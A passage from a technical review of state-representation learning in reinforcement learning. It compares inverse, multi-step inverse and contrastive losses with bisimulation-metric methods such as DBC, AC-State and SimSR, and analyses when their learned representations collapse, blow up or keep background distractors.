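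The failure also occurs outside toy examples. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) trained encoders on video of a real robot arm moving between nine positions. The encoder trained with a one-step inverse model merged three positions that were far apart, at the centre-left, centre and centre-right, as the theory predicted. An autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, merged neighbouring positions because they looked alike.

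### Consecutive or shuffled?

Allen and colleagues repair the one-step model with a contrastive loss. They take a batch of consecutive observations and make false pairs by shuffling the second observation of each pair. A classifier g then receives two representations and estimates the probability that they come from consecutive observations:

L_ratio = average of −log g(correct label | z, z′)

In the corridor, an agent that wanders at random spends equal time in each cell and has two possible next cells. With the cell number as the representation, a third of the shuffled pairs look consecutive by chance, so even the best classifier has a loss of 0.37. With the remainder modulo 3, the lowest possible loss is 0.64, barely better than a constant encoder's 0.69. A jump from cell 0 to cell 4 is impossible, but it changes the remainder from 0 to 1, just as an ordinary step to the right can. The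 contrastive loss therefore penalises merging cells with the same remainder, which the inverse loss allows.

The contrastive loss is not enough on its own because it ignores actions. Suppose two rooms each have one door to a kitchen and one to a garden. In the first room the left door leads to the kitchen, and in the second it leads to the garden. An agent that picks doors at random reaches both places equally often from either room. If the agent also enters the two rooms equally often from everywhere else, merging them does not raise the contrastive loss. Merging them does raise the inverse loss, because arriving in the kitchen no longer reveals which door the agent took.

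### When the two conditions are enough

Allen and colleagues proved that two conditions behind these losses together guarantee a Markov abstraction. The theorem covers every policy that gives the same action probabilities to any two observations with the same representation. An agent whose actor sees only the representation always follows such a policy. They regard this class of policies as a compromise between the full and the on-policy bisimulation metrics.

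Let x and x′ be consecutive observations with representations z and z′. The inverse model for observations follows from Bayes' rule:

I(a | x, x′) = P(x′ | x, a) · π(a | x) / P(x′ | x)

I(a | z, z′) is the same probability when only the representations are known. For every policy in the class and at every time step, the theorem requires:

1. **The inverse-model condition.** I(a | z, z′) = I(a | x, x′) for every action and every pair x, x′ that has the representations z, z′.
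2. **The density-ratio condition.** P(z′ | z) / P(z′) = P(x′ | z) / P(x′) for every x′ that has the representation z′.

The ratios in the second condition measure how much more likely an outcome becomes once the previous representation is known. The contrastive classifier estimates such a ratio as g/(1 − g), where g is the probability it gives that a pair is consecutive.

The proof follows the agent's belief, meaning the probability of each underlying observation given what the agent remembers. Rearranging the density-ratio condition gives

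P(x′ | z) / P(z′ | z) = P(x′) / P(z′)

The right-hand side is the probability of x′ given only its representation z′, and the left-hand side is the probability given both z′ and the previous representation z. Since they are equal, knowing z as well as z′ does not change the belief about x′. Under the inverse-model condition, the action has the same probability whichever observations produced z and z′, so knowing the action does not change the belief either.

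One step of history therefore does not change the present belief. By induction, longer histories don't either, because an earlier step could affect the present belief only by changing the belief about the step in between. The predicted rewards and next representations are then also independent of history.

The corridor shows why this argument needs both conditions. The modulo-3 encoder meets the inverse-model condition but fails the density-ratio condition, which requires cells 0 and 3 to have equal ratios because they have the same representation. From remainder 0, a randomly wandering agent reaches cell 0 with probability ¼, compared with ⅙ overall, so the ratio for cell 0 is 1.5. The ratio for cell 3 is 0 because neither cell 0 nor cell 3 leads there in one step. A constant encoder meets the density-ratio condition, since both ratios are always 1, but fails the inverse-model condition.

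The encoder in Allen and colleagues' four-state example has the same flaw as the modulo-3 encoder. The example has two outer states and two middle states, and the encoder merges the middle ones. Action a₁ moves the agent into the middle or keeps it there, and action a₀ moves it out. Both actions are easy to identify from the representations, so the inverse-model condition holds. But a₀ leads to a different outer state from each middle state, so its result depends on which outer state the agent came from, however many times it has repeated a₁ since.

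A second theorem shows that any Markov abstraction satisfying the inverse-model condition must also satisfy the density-ratio condition. Together, the two conditions are sufficient for an abstraction to be Markov but not necessary, because a Markov abstraction can violate the inverse-model condition for individual observations and satisfy it only on average.

A Markov abstraction can still merge states that call for different actions. Allen and colleagues change their example so that a₁ always leads to one of the two middle states at random. The past then gives no information about which one the agent is in, so a representation that merges them is Markov. But a₀ still leads to different places from the two states, so an agent that could tell them apart might benefit from acting differently in each.

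The training loss rules out this merger because it is stricter than the theorem's condition. The classifier is trained on individual pairs of observations, so an encoder that minimizes the loss has to preserve the ratio P(x′ | x)/P(x′) for each x, rather than an average over all observations with the same representation. Allen and colleagues proved that an encoder that meets both this stricter condition and the inverse-model condition merges only observations that are "kinematically inseparable", a term Misra and colleagues introduced in 2020. Observations are kinematically inseparable if they lead to the same places under every action and the agent reaches them from the same places by the same actions.

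### The 2021 experiments

The full training loss has a third term:

L = α · L_inv + β · L_ratio + η · L_smooth, with L_smooth = average of max(0, ‖z′ − z‖ − d₀)²

The last term penalises consecutive representations that are more than a distance d₀ apart. A constant encoder would make this term zero, so the other two terms are needed to prevent collapse. Allen and colleagues justified the term with a small test. They gave one agent its true position on a grid and another the same positions with shuffled labels. Both inputs were Markov and contained the same information, but the agent with shuffled labels learned much more slowly.

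They first tested the method without the smoothness term on a six-by-six grid, where the agent saw each position as a small noisy image. The agent moved at random without rewards, and they trained an encoder with two outputs on these steps for 3,000 updates. They then froze the encoder and trained a standard value-learning agent on its outputs to reach a goal. Over 300 repetitions, this agent learned as fast as one that received the true position. Encoders trained by reconstruction or by predicting the next image did worse, as did one trained with the contrastive loss alone, which often failed to converge.

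However, an encoder trained with only the inverse loss did just as well as the full method, so the experiment supports the inverse loss but not the need for the second condition. Allen and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect the same result elsewhere, and their counterexample supports this, but on this grid gradient descent found a good encoder without the second condition. The advantage over image prediction was speed, as the encoder that predicted images caught up when given 30,000 updates.

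The other test used six image-based tasks from the Control Suite. Allen and colleagues added their loss to a soft actor-critic agent that trained on randomly cropped or shifted images. They first trained the encoder without rewards on ten episodes of random behaviour, then kept training it with the new loss during ordinary reinforcement learning. Over ten runs per task, the agent learned faster than the unmodified one on four tasks and slower on one. Final scores were mostly the same, with one task better and one worse. The method had a larger advantage over DBC, DeepMDP and the contrastive method CURL.

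Cheetah run was the slower task, and Allen and colleagues suspect that ten episodes of random movement gave the encoder too few of the states that a running cheetah passes through. Removing the initial training or the smoothness term made the results slightly worse overall, although the agent without initial training did a little better on finger spin, and the one without smoothness started fastest on cheetah run. Both reduced versions still beat the unmodified agent on three of the six tasks. Allen and colleagues did not remove the inverse or the contrastive loss separately on the Control Suite, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

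In 2021 this was good evidence that labels from actions and time can speed up learning even when rewards are available, but it did not show filtering, because the Control Suite tasks had plain backgrounds and the noise in the grid images was random.

### Why the contrastive loss keeps the video

A background that changes predictably makes the contrastive task much easier. If the looping video of 100 frames plays behind the corridor, frame 41 always follows frame 40, but a shuffled pair has consecutive frames only one time in a hundred. The table gives the lowest loss for each encoder when the agent moves at random.

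| What the encoder outputs | Inverse loss | Contrastive loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| The video frame | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| The cell and the video frame | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same vector always | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

An encoder that keeps only the video has a far lower contrastive loss than one that keeps only the agent's cell. Adding the inverse loss makes the encoder keep the cell, but the encoder that minimizes the sum of the two losses still keeps the video as well.

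The theorem does not require the encoder to keep the video. If the video starts at a random frame and the agent ignores it, the cell alone satisfies both conditions, because the next frame is independent of both the agent's current cell and its next one. The encoder keeps the video because the classifier learns a stricter version, which applies to individual observations. The current frame makes one particular next frame a hundred times more likely, and an encoder that drops the frame loses this ratio. This strictness stops the encoder from merging Allen and colleagues' two middle states, but it also makes the encoder keep distractors.

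HOMER, a contrastive method by Misra and colleagues, can treat two images of the same task state as different states because their exogenous noise differs. Efroni and colleagues proved that this happens when the noise is deterministic. The number of learned states then grows with the number of backgrounds.

Their experiments supported this. In a small decision problem without exogenous noise, HOMER learned to recognise the task state well. Once they added 100 noise variables, each with a 10 per cent chance of flipping at every step, its accuracy fell sharply, while that of a one-step inverse model fell only slightly. In a grid world with coloured ellipses drifting across the image, HOMER was no better than random guessing. Lamb and colleagues give the everyday example of a road, where a contrastive loss leads the encoder to distinguish every arrangement of cars on the far side of a central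 barrier.

Unpredictable noise does not cause this problem. A background picture chosen at random at each step carries no information about whether two observations are consecutive. Like self-prediction without rewards, the contrastive loss therefore fails when the background is easy for an encoder to follow over time.

### Predicting the first of several actions

The encoder does not lower the inverse loss by tracking the video, so one option is to drop the contrastive loss and make the inverse task harder. A multi-step inverse model receives two observations k steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took between them.

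In the corridor, two steps are enough to reveal that the encoder merges cells 0 and 3. An agent starting in cell 1 ends up in cell 0 if it goes left twice and in cell 3 if it goes right twice. The modulo-3 encoder gives both end points remainder 0, so the model cannot predict whether the first step was left or right. With an encoder that keeps the two cells apart, the model can predict the first step correctly in both cases.

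Efroni and colleagues built an exploration method on a related task. Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), sends the agent along fixed sequences of actions, which they call paths, and trains a classifier to guess from the final observation x which path v the agent followed. Because a fixed path does not react to the background, the probability of an observation splits into three factors:

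P(x | v) = q(x | s, ξ) · P(s | v) · P(ξ)

Here q is the probability that the task state s and noise ξ produce the image x. If the agent picks each path equally often, Bayes' rule gives

P(v | x) = P(s | v) / sum over paths u of P(s | u)

The factors with ξ cancel, so the best possible guess about the path depends only on the task state, however predictable the video is. In contrastive learning, they do not cancel because the label (consecutive or shuffled) depends on the background.

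PPE uses these guesses to find paths that end in the same place. From cell 0, for example, both "left, left" and "right, left" end in cell 0. A perfect classifier gives the two paths equal probability for every image, so PPE discards one of them. It then extends the remaining paths by one action and repeats the procedure.

With S task states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a set F of possible classifiers, the number of episodes PPE needs to find paths to all reachable task states is of order

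S² · A² · H · log(|F| · S · A · H / δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The number of backgrounds does not appear. Besides nearly deterministic movement, the guarantee requires the agent to start from nearly the same task state each time, and the permitted randomness shrinks as S and H grow.

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a combination lock with ten actions at each step, in which a wrong action ruins the rest of the episode. PPE solved locks of up to 40 steps. A standard policy-learning agent with an exploration bonus solved locks of 10 steps but not 20. HOMER, a one-step inverse model and a bisimulation method all failed to solve even a 5-step lock within half a million episodes. These locks suit PPE because they are deterministic and the agent can restart any number of times.

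### AC-State and its guarantee

Lamb and colleagues removed the need for restarts. Their method, AC-State, learns from a single long run and minimises the average of

−log P(aₜ | φ(xₜ), φ(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

with k drawn at random between 1 and a maximum K. This loss alone would still allow an encoder to keep the whole image, so AC-State looks for the encoder with the fewest different outputs among those that reach the lowest loss. In practice it approximates this with a bottleneck that limits how much information gets through and converts the representation to one of a limited number of codes. Filtering therefore depends on the bottleneck as well as on the inverse model.

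The guarantee is that, with unlimited data, AC-State recovers exactly the task part of the state. It assumes:

- a finite number of task states with deterministic transitions;
- a route of at most D steps between any two of them;
- exogenous noise that the agent's actions do not affect;
- training data that cover all task states and actions, from a policy that ignores the noise.

Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption rules out continuous control, including the simulated robots of the Control Suite, and that the second rules out irreversible damage. The last assumption resembles the condition under which the on-policy bisimulation metric ignores noise. If the agent goes right on even video frames and left on odd ones, an inverse model will use the frame to predict the action.

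The proof has two parts. First, noise that is independent of the actions cancels out of the best prediction, as it does for PPE, so the encoder can drop it without making predictions worse. Second, merging any two distinct task states makes at least one prediction worse.

In the robot arm experiment, AC-State recovered all nine positions despite a television, flashing lights and moving toy birds in view. Lamb and colleagues also trained it on a picture of nine mazes, each with its own agent. When they supplied one agent's actions, the encoder learned that agent's position and discarded the positions of the other eight. This is a demanding test of filtering because all the agents look and move alike, and only the link to the actions distinguishes the relevant one.

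### Two loops and a correction

In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found that the second half of the proof wrongly assumes that the agent can reach any two task states from some common starting state in the same number of steps, and that this never requires more than D steps. They call the smallest such number the witness distance of the two states. If the inverse task covers fewer steps than the witness distance, the model may never have to tell the two states apart.

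One of their counterexamples has four states, a, b, c and d. The agent's choice of action matters only in a, where going left takes it round a three-step loop, a → b → c → a, and going right takes it round a two-step loop, a → d → a. The longest of the shortest routes between states has three steps, so D = 3. But a route from a to c and a route from a to d can have the same length only if they have at least four steps. With K = 3, AC-State can therefore merge c and d without increasing its loss.

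A larger K solves this, but it may have to be much larger than D. Levine and colleagues proved that a finite witness distance is at most 2D² + D, and they constructed cases in which AC-State fails for any K up to roughly D²/2. In the corridor, the longest route has five steps, so D is 5 and the bound is 55, but three steps are enough to separate every pair of cells.

Sometimes no K is large enough. Suppose both loops have three steps, with left leading to b and then c, and right leading to d and then e, before the agent returns to a. The agent can be in b only one step after leaving a and in c only two steps after, so no common starting state leads to both in the same number of steps, and an inverse model that is given k never has to distinguish b from c. AC-State merges b with c and d with e. The merged states no longer determine what happens next, since the one for b and c can lead either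 back to itself or to a.

Levine and colleagues' fix, ACDF, adds a self-prediction loss, which requires the next representation to be predictable from the current one and the action. An encoder that merges b and c fails this requirement. Levine and colleagues proved that if the inverse model's horizon, K, is large enough, the smallest encoder that minimises the combined loss is correct, even when the agent visits states in a fixed cycle. In other constructions, ACDF also learns a wrong encoder if K is below roughly D²/4.

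AC-State and ACDF were both tested on images of nine mazes, eight of which contained randomly moving distractors. Both learned an encoder good enough for planning in all 20 training runs. In a version where the agent's movements were periodic, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19.

Levine and colleagues describe the failures as in some sense edge cases. If the agent can stay in place in even one state, as it can at the corridor's walls, AC-State should succeed with K = D. But many real systems cannot stay still, and in small simulated problems the added loss also reduced how much data and how many steps the inverse model needed.

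These guarantees still apply only to finite sets of task states. *Agent-Controller Representations* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) applied multi-step inverse models to continuous states, but Levine and colleagues describe the approach in that setting as an empirical technique.

### A one-step model in 2026

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, returned to the simplest inverse model and combined it with self-prediction:

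‖predicted next representation − actual next representation‖² + λ · ‖predicted action − actual action‖²

Their model learns from recorded images and continuous actions, without rewards, a stop-gradient or a penalty on the distribution of representations. Earlier models of this type combined an inverse loss with several other safeguards against collapse.

The corridor shows why the two losses work well together. Suppose an encoder merges two cells but still predicts every next representation exactly. After enough steps left, an agent that started in the lower cell is in cell 0 when one that started in the upper cell is in cell 1, so the encoder must also merge cells 0 and 1. Stepping right from those cells shows that it must merge cells 1 and 2 as well, and so on up to cell 5. An encoder that ignores the background and predicts perfectly must therefore either keep all six cells apart or merge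 them all, and the inverse loss rules out merging them all.

Ivashkov and colleagues trained the model on images of a dot that moved according to a two-number action. The encoder had 64 outputs, but its representations varied almost entirely along two directions and formed a map of the dot's position. Without the inverse loss, the representations of all positions collapsed to one point. When they added a second dot that moved at random, the representations still varied along only two directions.

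In another test, a triangle moved and turned. When the recorded actions included only the movement, a decoder trained afterwards on the representations drew a round blob in the right place. When the actions also included the turning, it drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way.

They then compared the model with LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty on four planning tasks, using the same encoder and predictor. The two performed about equally at moving between rooms, reaching with an arm and pushing a block. The inverse model succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts at moving a cube with a robot arm, compared with 59 per cent for the Gaussian penalty. The model did much worse on all four tasks with self-prediction alone.

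This is strong evidence that a one-step inverse model can prevent total collapse in practice, despite the counterexamples. The evidence on distractors is weaker. Ivashkov and colleagues explain that the model drops the random dot because the dot is unpredictable and does not help to predict the action, so keeping it would only raise the self-prediction loss. But a looping video is perfectly predictable, so keeping it would raise neither the self-prediction loss nor the action-prediction loss, and unlike AC-State, the model has no bottleneck to remove it.

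They also list cases in which actions are a poor guide. Two actions may produce the same visible change. Their encoder sees one image at a time, and a single image does not show speed. If the recorded behaviour was related to something in the background, the encoder may keep that too.

The block-pushing task suggests a further weakness of the inverse model. The agent moves its own position directly but turns the block only by touching it. Ivashkov and colleagues trained small networks to recover the agent's position and the block's orientation from the representation. For position, the networks explained 99 per cent of the variation with either the inverse model or the Gaussian penalty as the safeguard. For orientation, they explained 88 per cent with the inverse model and 99 per cent with the Gaussian penalty.

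## Why bisimulation-trained representations collapse or blow up

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found that DBC's representations can shrink towards a single point when rewards are rare, and can also grow without limit. They added an inverse model to DBC because of these problems. Echchahed and Castro list both as known weaknesses of DBC.

Representations grow without limit because of errors in the learned transition model. Collapse has two possible causes. The on-policy metric may assign distance zero to different states, so even a perfect encoder would merge them. Or the metric may keep the states apart, but training fails to learn the distance between them. Better data or optimisation can help only in the second case.

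### How far apart two states can be

The argument starts from a version of the on-policy metric with a separate weight on each term:

d(s, t) = c_R · |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + c_T · W(d)(P^π(· | s), P^π(· | t))

Setting c_R = 1 and c_T = γ gives the metric used so far. Let D be the largest distance between any two states, called the diameter, and let G be the largest gap between their average rewards under the policy. A transport plan moves a total probability of 1, and no part of it travels further than D, so the Wasserstein distance is at most D. Every distance is therefore at most c_R · G + c_T · D. This includes the largest one, so D ≤ c_R · G + c_T · D, which rearranges to

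D ≤ c_R · G / (1 − c_T)

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this result a reason for caution. In the corridor, G is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the policy earns the same average reward in every state, G is zero, so every distance is also zero, whatever the environment looks like.

This can happen even when the policy earns rewards. In the three-state example of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the policy's average reward is ½ in every state, so G is again zero.

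Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also derived an equation for the average distance. Suppose the policy and the environment are both deterministic. The Wasserstein distance is then just the distance between the two next states. Now draw two states independently from the distribution that the policy settles into in the long run. One step later, the pair still has the same distribution, so the average distance has not changed. Averaging both sides of the metric's equation gives

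average distance = c_R · (average reward gap) / (1 − c_T)

For example, a policy that goes right from cell 4 and left from cell 5 makes the agent alternate between them. Two independent draws of the agent's position differ half the time, so the average reward gap is ½. Trajectories starting from the two cells have rewards that differ by 1 at every step, so the distance between the cells is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The average distance is therefore 5, which is ten times the average reward gap, matching the equation.

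If transitions are random, the equation becomes an upper bound, because the optimal transport plan gives an average distance no larger than pairing the next states independently does. Batches from a replay buffer also break the assumptions, since they mix data from many policies.

The average distance shrinks quickly when rewards are rare. If the agent earns 1 in a fraction p of its steps and 0 in the rest, the average reward gap is 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.001, the average distance is 0.02, on a scale that goes up to 10. It is just as small when p is 0.999 and the agent earns the reward at almost every step. Individual distances can still be large when the average is small. If an agent always goes right, it ends up staying in cell 5, so the average distance is zero, but cells 0 and 5 are still 4.10 apart.

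### Before the first reward

Suppose the agent starts in cell 0 and has never reached cell 5. Every stored reward is zero, so only the discounted future term remains in the metric loss's target. With an accurate model, each round of updates reduces the largest distance by at least a tenth, and the representations converge to a single point, which is a mistake under some policies but not others.

If the agent always goes left, the exact on-policy metric also merges cells 0 to 4, so the collapse comes from the objective itself and is not a mistake.

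An agent that moves at random, by contrast, reaches cell 5 after 30 steps on average, so its future does depend on where it is. Under this policy, cell 4 is worth 2.38 and cell 0 is worth 0.59, so they must be at least 1.79 apart. The target computed from the first few steps is still zero because the data do not yet contain the reward that separates the two cells, but zero is now wrong. The error does not last long in the six-cell corridor. If the reward were 100 cells away, a random agent would need 10,100 steps on average to find it, and the encoder would train on targets of zero until then.

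Merging the cells can then make the reward harder to obtain. In the corridor, a policy that takes the same action everywhere can still reach the reward by always going right. But if the reward lies behind 20 junctions, ten requiring a left turn and ten a right, and a wrong turn sends the agent back to the start, a policy that can't tell the junctions apart does best by choosing each turn with a fair coin. It succeeds about once in a million attempts. The metric loss keeps the junctions merged until the agent finds the reward, and while they are merged the agent almost never reaches it.

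The metric loss causes only part of the difficulty. Even an agent that can tell the junctions apart cannot know which turns are right until it first succeeds. After that, it can learn a separate action for each junction, whereas an agent that has merged the junctions must first separate their representations. Plain soft actor-critic also trains on zero rewards until the first success, but none of its losses directly pulls pairs of representations together.

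The full metric does not depend on the agent's current policy. Cells 0 and 3 stay 4.99 apart even if the agent always goes left, because going right from them would eventually earn different rewards. The full metric becomes zero everywhere only if no action earns more in one state than in another. But an agent would have to know about the reward to compute the full metric, so if it estimated the metric from the same stored steps, it would also get zero for every pair.

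Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, also trace collapse under sparse rewards to the diameter bound. Their method replaces the observed reward gap with the gap between two noisy reward predictions, and they prove that this keeps the expected diameter above zero. However, a positive diameter does not guarantee an informative representation. If the predictions differed only by random noise of equal variance, every pair of observations would be equally far apart on average, including two pictures of the same cell, and the representation would contain no information about where the agent is.

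### A convergence theorem that assumes the policy improves

The convergence proof of Zhang and colleagues covers only "a policy that is continuously improving". If the policy becomes optimal and stops changing, the metric has a fixed target and converges too. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong object that the proof assumes continuous improvement, which is itself in doubt. DBC's policy takes the representation as its input, so it can keep improving only if the representation distinguishes the states that matter. If the representation collapses, the policy cannot keep improving and the theorem no longer applies.

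Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, dropped the assumption. They analysed a procedure for problems with known rewards and transition probabilities, which repeats four steps:

1. Apply the metric's equation n times to approximate the on-policy metric.
2. Group states that lie within a radius ε of each other.
3. Compute the value of the current policy for each group.
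4. Choose a better action in each original state, using those values.

The fourth step lets the procedure recover from a collapsed metric. Under "always go left", the metric merges cells 0 to 4 and gives the group a value of 0, while cell 5 has a value of 1. The procedure then evaluates each cell separately. Since a step right from cell 4 leads to cell 5, the policy switches to going right in cells 4 and 5, and in the next metric cell 4 is 9 away from cell 3. A deep agent such as DBC has no equivalent step, because its policy takes the merged representation as input instead of the original states. An on-policy metric therefore keeps a learner stuck only if the policy also depends on the collapsed representation or the data lack the reward.

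Kemertas and Jepson's guarantee allows the policy to oscillate forever, but the bound is loose. With a discount of 0.9 and no other errors, the eventual loss in value is at most 3,600ε. Values in the corridor go up to 10, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.003.

The test problems each had 200 states that form 20 groups of equivalent states. In one problem, one action moves the agent to the next group, the other sends it back to the first, and only the last group gives a reward. The procedure found the 20 groups when the policy moved only part of the way towards the improved policy at each iteration, but the grouping kept changing when the policy switched completely.

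A simpler version, which reset the metric to zero after every policy change, failed if it applied the equation too few times. Applying it n times from zero compares only the next n rewards. With seven applications, the first 13 groups are all too far from the reward to differ, so the distances between them are exactly zero, which is another kind of collapse. Starting from the previous metric avoided the problem.

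Changes in the policy also move the encoder's target, and a small change may move it a long way. Kemertas and Jepson proved that if the action probabilities in every state change by at most α in total variation distance, each on-policy distance changes by at most 2c_R · α/(1 − c_T)². In the corridor, the factor multiplying α is 200, so a shift of one percentage point could change a distance by up to 2. With a discount of 0.99, the factor is 20,000.

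### How errors in the model make distances explode

The diameter bound limits distances in the corridor to 10, but its proof uses the true transitions. DBC uses a learned model, and nothing in its loss prevents the model from predicting representations that no real observation has, so the bound does not rule out explosion.

Suppose the model predicts successors that are 1.2 times as far apart as the current representations. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is then at least 0.9 · 1.2 = 1.08 times the current distance. Once the encoder matches that target, the model stretches the new distance by the same factor. Even if all rewards are equal, distances grow by 8 per cent per round and are about ten times as large after 30 rounds. A stop-gradient does not prevent this growth, because it fixes the target only during a single update, and the agent computes the next target from the enlarged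 representations.

Growth continues whenever the model stretches distances by a factor greater than 1/c_T. At the common setting of c_T = 0.99, stretching them by just over 1 per cent is enough, while at 0.5 the model would have to more than double them. DBC trains its model to predict the real next representations, but the model can lag behind a changing encoder.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong give a condition that prevents this. The state space must be compact, which for a set of vectors means that it is bounded and contains its boundary. The model's predictions must also always lie in a closed part of that space, so the model can only predict states that exist. No two predictions can then be further apart than the diameter D. This restores the step of the proof that a faulty model breaks, so the metric is again unique and the same limit on distances holds. A practical way to enforce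 a limit is to cap the length of every representation and prediction. In the corridor example, the cap is 5.

Kemertas and Jepson later proved that the 2-Wasserstein version of the metric also has a unique solution, so the condition concerns the model rather than the type of Wasserstein distance.

### Measurements on the sparse pole task

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong looked for both effects in their pole-balancing task with the narrowed reward range. The agent earned a reward only when the pole was within 0.12 degrees of upright, although the episode still didn't end until the pole reached 12 degrees. The agent received positions and speeds instead of images, and a four-layer encoder turned them into 50 numbers.

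The length of DBC's representations grew until training diverged. When the researchers capped the length, it stayed stable and the agent learned the task. The growth is direct evidence of explosion, and the result with the cap supports the explanation above, since the cap prevents endless growth.

They tested the equation for average distance with c_T set to 0.5, where it predicts that the average distance is 2c_R times the average reward gap. In their training batches, the ratio of average distance to average reward gap converged to the predicted value, even though the batches came from a replay buffer and did not strictly meet the equation's assumptions. So a trained representation does shrink in proportion to the average reward gap.

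Neither measurement showed an encoder mapping every state to one point. The task was meant to have sparse rewards, and DBC's representation exploded on it. The evidence for collapse is the proof, the measured ratio and DBC's poor scores when rewards are sparse, but those scores alone can't distinguish collapse from explosion.

In a further comparison over ten runs, DBC was much more robust on the same task with both weights set to 0.5. This setting lowers the largest possible distance from 100 to 1 and makes runaway growth far less likely. But it also halves the weight on rewards, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

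### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that keeps exploring may eventually find the missing reward, but in offline reinforcement learning the agent has only a fixed set of recorded steps. Researchers in this setting also often train the encoder first and then freeze it. In *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied why bisimulation methods had done badly in offline reinforcement learning.

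The metric loss measures the residual, which is the difference between the learned distance and the target computed from it. The error is the difference between the learned distance and the exact one. If the residual is zero for every pair of states that the policy can visit, the error is zero too. When some transitions are missing, a zero residual no longer guarantees a zero error.

Suppose the dataset contains just two steps in the corridor, both going right from cell 3 to cell 4, with different video frames in the background. The exact distance between the two pictures of cell 3 is zero, but an encoder can place them 9 apart and the two pictures of cell 4 10 apart. The target is then 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9, so the residual is zero while the error is 9. No step in the dataset starts in cell 4, so nothing corrects the distance of 10. Missing transitions therefore leave the distances undetermined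 instead of forcing them to zero, and an encoder can keep the background without increasing the residual.

Zang and colleagues measured both quantities for a trained agent in a simulated robot task, using between 100 and 2,000 recorded transitions. The mean squared residual never exceeded 0.0032, while the mean squared error was between 0.279 and 0.292. These results are weaker support than they appear, because the exact distance was not computed. Zang and colleagues used the difference in value between the two states instead, on the grounds that it equals the distance when everything is deterministic. The two measures often differ even then, since reward differences at different steps can cancel in the value difference but not in the distance. The error also did not fall as the number of transitions grew, although larger samples leave fewer gaps in the data. Some of the error may therefore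 come from the substitute measure.

The second cause they identify is the scale of the rewards. With c_R = 1 and a discount of 0.99, the diameter bound is 100 times the largest reward gap, while SimSR's cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so the encoder may be unable to reach its target distances. On recordings of a running robot, the target stayed above the learned distance throughout training. The effective dimension, which measures how many independent directions the representations use, fell substantially and became unstable. So rewards can cause dimensional collapse when they are too large for the chosen distance, as well as total collapse when they are all equal.

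Zang and colleagues rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and set c_R to 1 − γ, which limits exact distances to at most 1. A smaller c_R loosens the bound on value error, which is proportional to 1/c_R, so they recommend the largest c_R that the distance formula can accommodate. MICo's formula has no upper limit, and rescaling made MICo worse.

One proposed change to the loss, meant to handle missing transitions, penalises a learned distance more for being below its target than for being above it. As this asymmetry increases, the learned distance approaches the largest one that any recorded pair of actions supports. The change does not fix the two-step example, because the residual there is zero and so the new loss is zero as well.

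They first tested both changes on 12 datasets of robot positions and speeds, with ten runs each. They trained the encoder for 100,000 steps, froze it, and then trained a standard offline agent on its outputs. Without rescaling, SimSR almost failed on every dataset. With rescaling, it matched the same agent without a learned representation, and adding the asymmetric loss improved its scores further. Scores were best when the loss gave 60 per cent of the weight to distances that were too short, and dropped sharply at 70 per cent.

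They then tested on eight image datasets from the Control Suite. The table gives the sum of the average scores on all eight, so the maximum is 8,000.

| Method used to train the encoder | Total score |
|---|---|
| MICo | 2,715 |
| MICo with the asymmetric loss | 3,253 |
| SimSR | 3,507 |
| SimSR with the asymmetric loss and rescaled rewards | 4,043 |
| One-step inverse model | 3,114 |
| CURL | 3,426 |
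| HOMER | 3,571 |

The changes clearly help, but the image results do not show how much each of the two changes to SimSR contributed. The modified SimSR had the best total score, but on recordings of an expert walker it scored 580 while the inverse model scored 850. The asymmetric loss does not remove the failure that motivated it, so it is unclear why it works.

### Finding out which collapse has happened

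When an encoder has merged two states, the metric loss is zero whether the policy makes them equivalent or the data lack the reward that separates them, so the loss cannot distinguish these cases. The ratio of average distance to average reward gap cannot distinguish them either, because both averages go to zero together.

A separate estimate of the exact distance would settle the question. In a simulator, a researcher can run the frozen policy once from each of the two states and add up the discounted absolute differences in reward at each step. If the policy and the simulator are deterministic, this sum is the on-policy distance. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after 1,000 steps leaves out less than 0.005. The test should include states the agent has never visited, such as those close to the reward.

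The researcher can then compare this distance with the target in the loss and with the distance between the two representations.

| Distance from the paired runs | Target in the loss | Distance between representations | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Zero | The on-policy metric itself merges the states |
| Above zero | Zero | Zero | The data lack the reward that separates the states, or the model's predictions hide it |
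| Above zero | Close to the true distance | Zero | Optimisation has failed to fit a correct target |
| Above zero | Growing past the diameter bound | Growing | The model is stretching distances |

The agent that always goes left belongs in the first row, and a random agent that has not yet found the reward belongs in the second. A single pair of runs is not enough for a random policy, because two runs from the same state can also differ. The gap in average return still gives a lower bound on the distance, so a large gap rules out the first row. To confirm the third row, the researcher can train the encoder directly on the distances from the paired runs with the policy frozen. If the states remain merged, neither the policy nor the missing rewards can be the cause.

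## Which safeguards against collapse work, and what they cost

A safeguard can limit the norm of the representations, add a loss that a collapsed encoder cannot minimise, change the rewards that the metric compares, or penalise representations for being too close together. These safeguards address different failures. An agent whose representations grow without bound needs a different safeguard from one that has never received a reward, even though both may score equally poorly.

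### Limits on length

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong keep every representation z inside a ball. Its diameter is the largest distance that the diameter bound allows under any policy, so its radius depends on the largest and smallest possible rewards, R_max and R_min:

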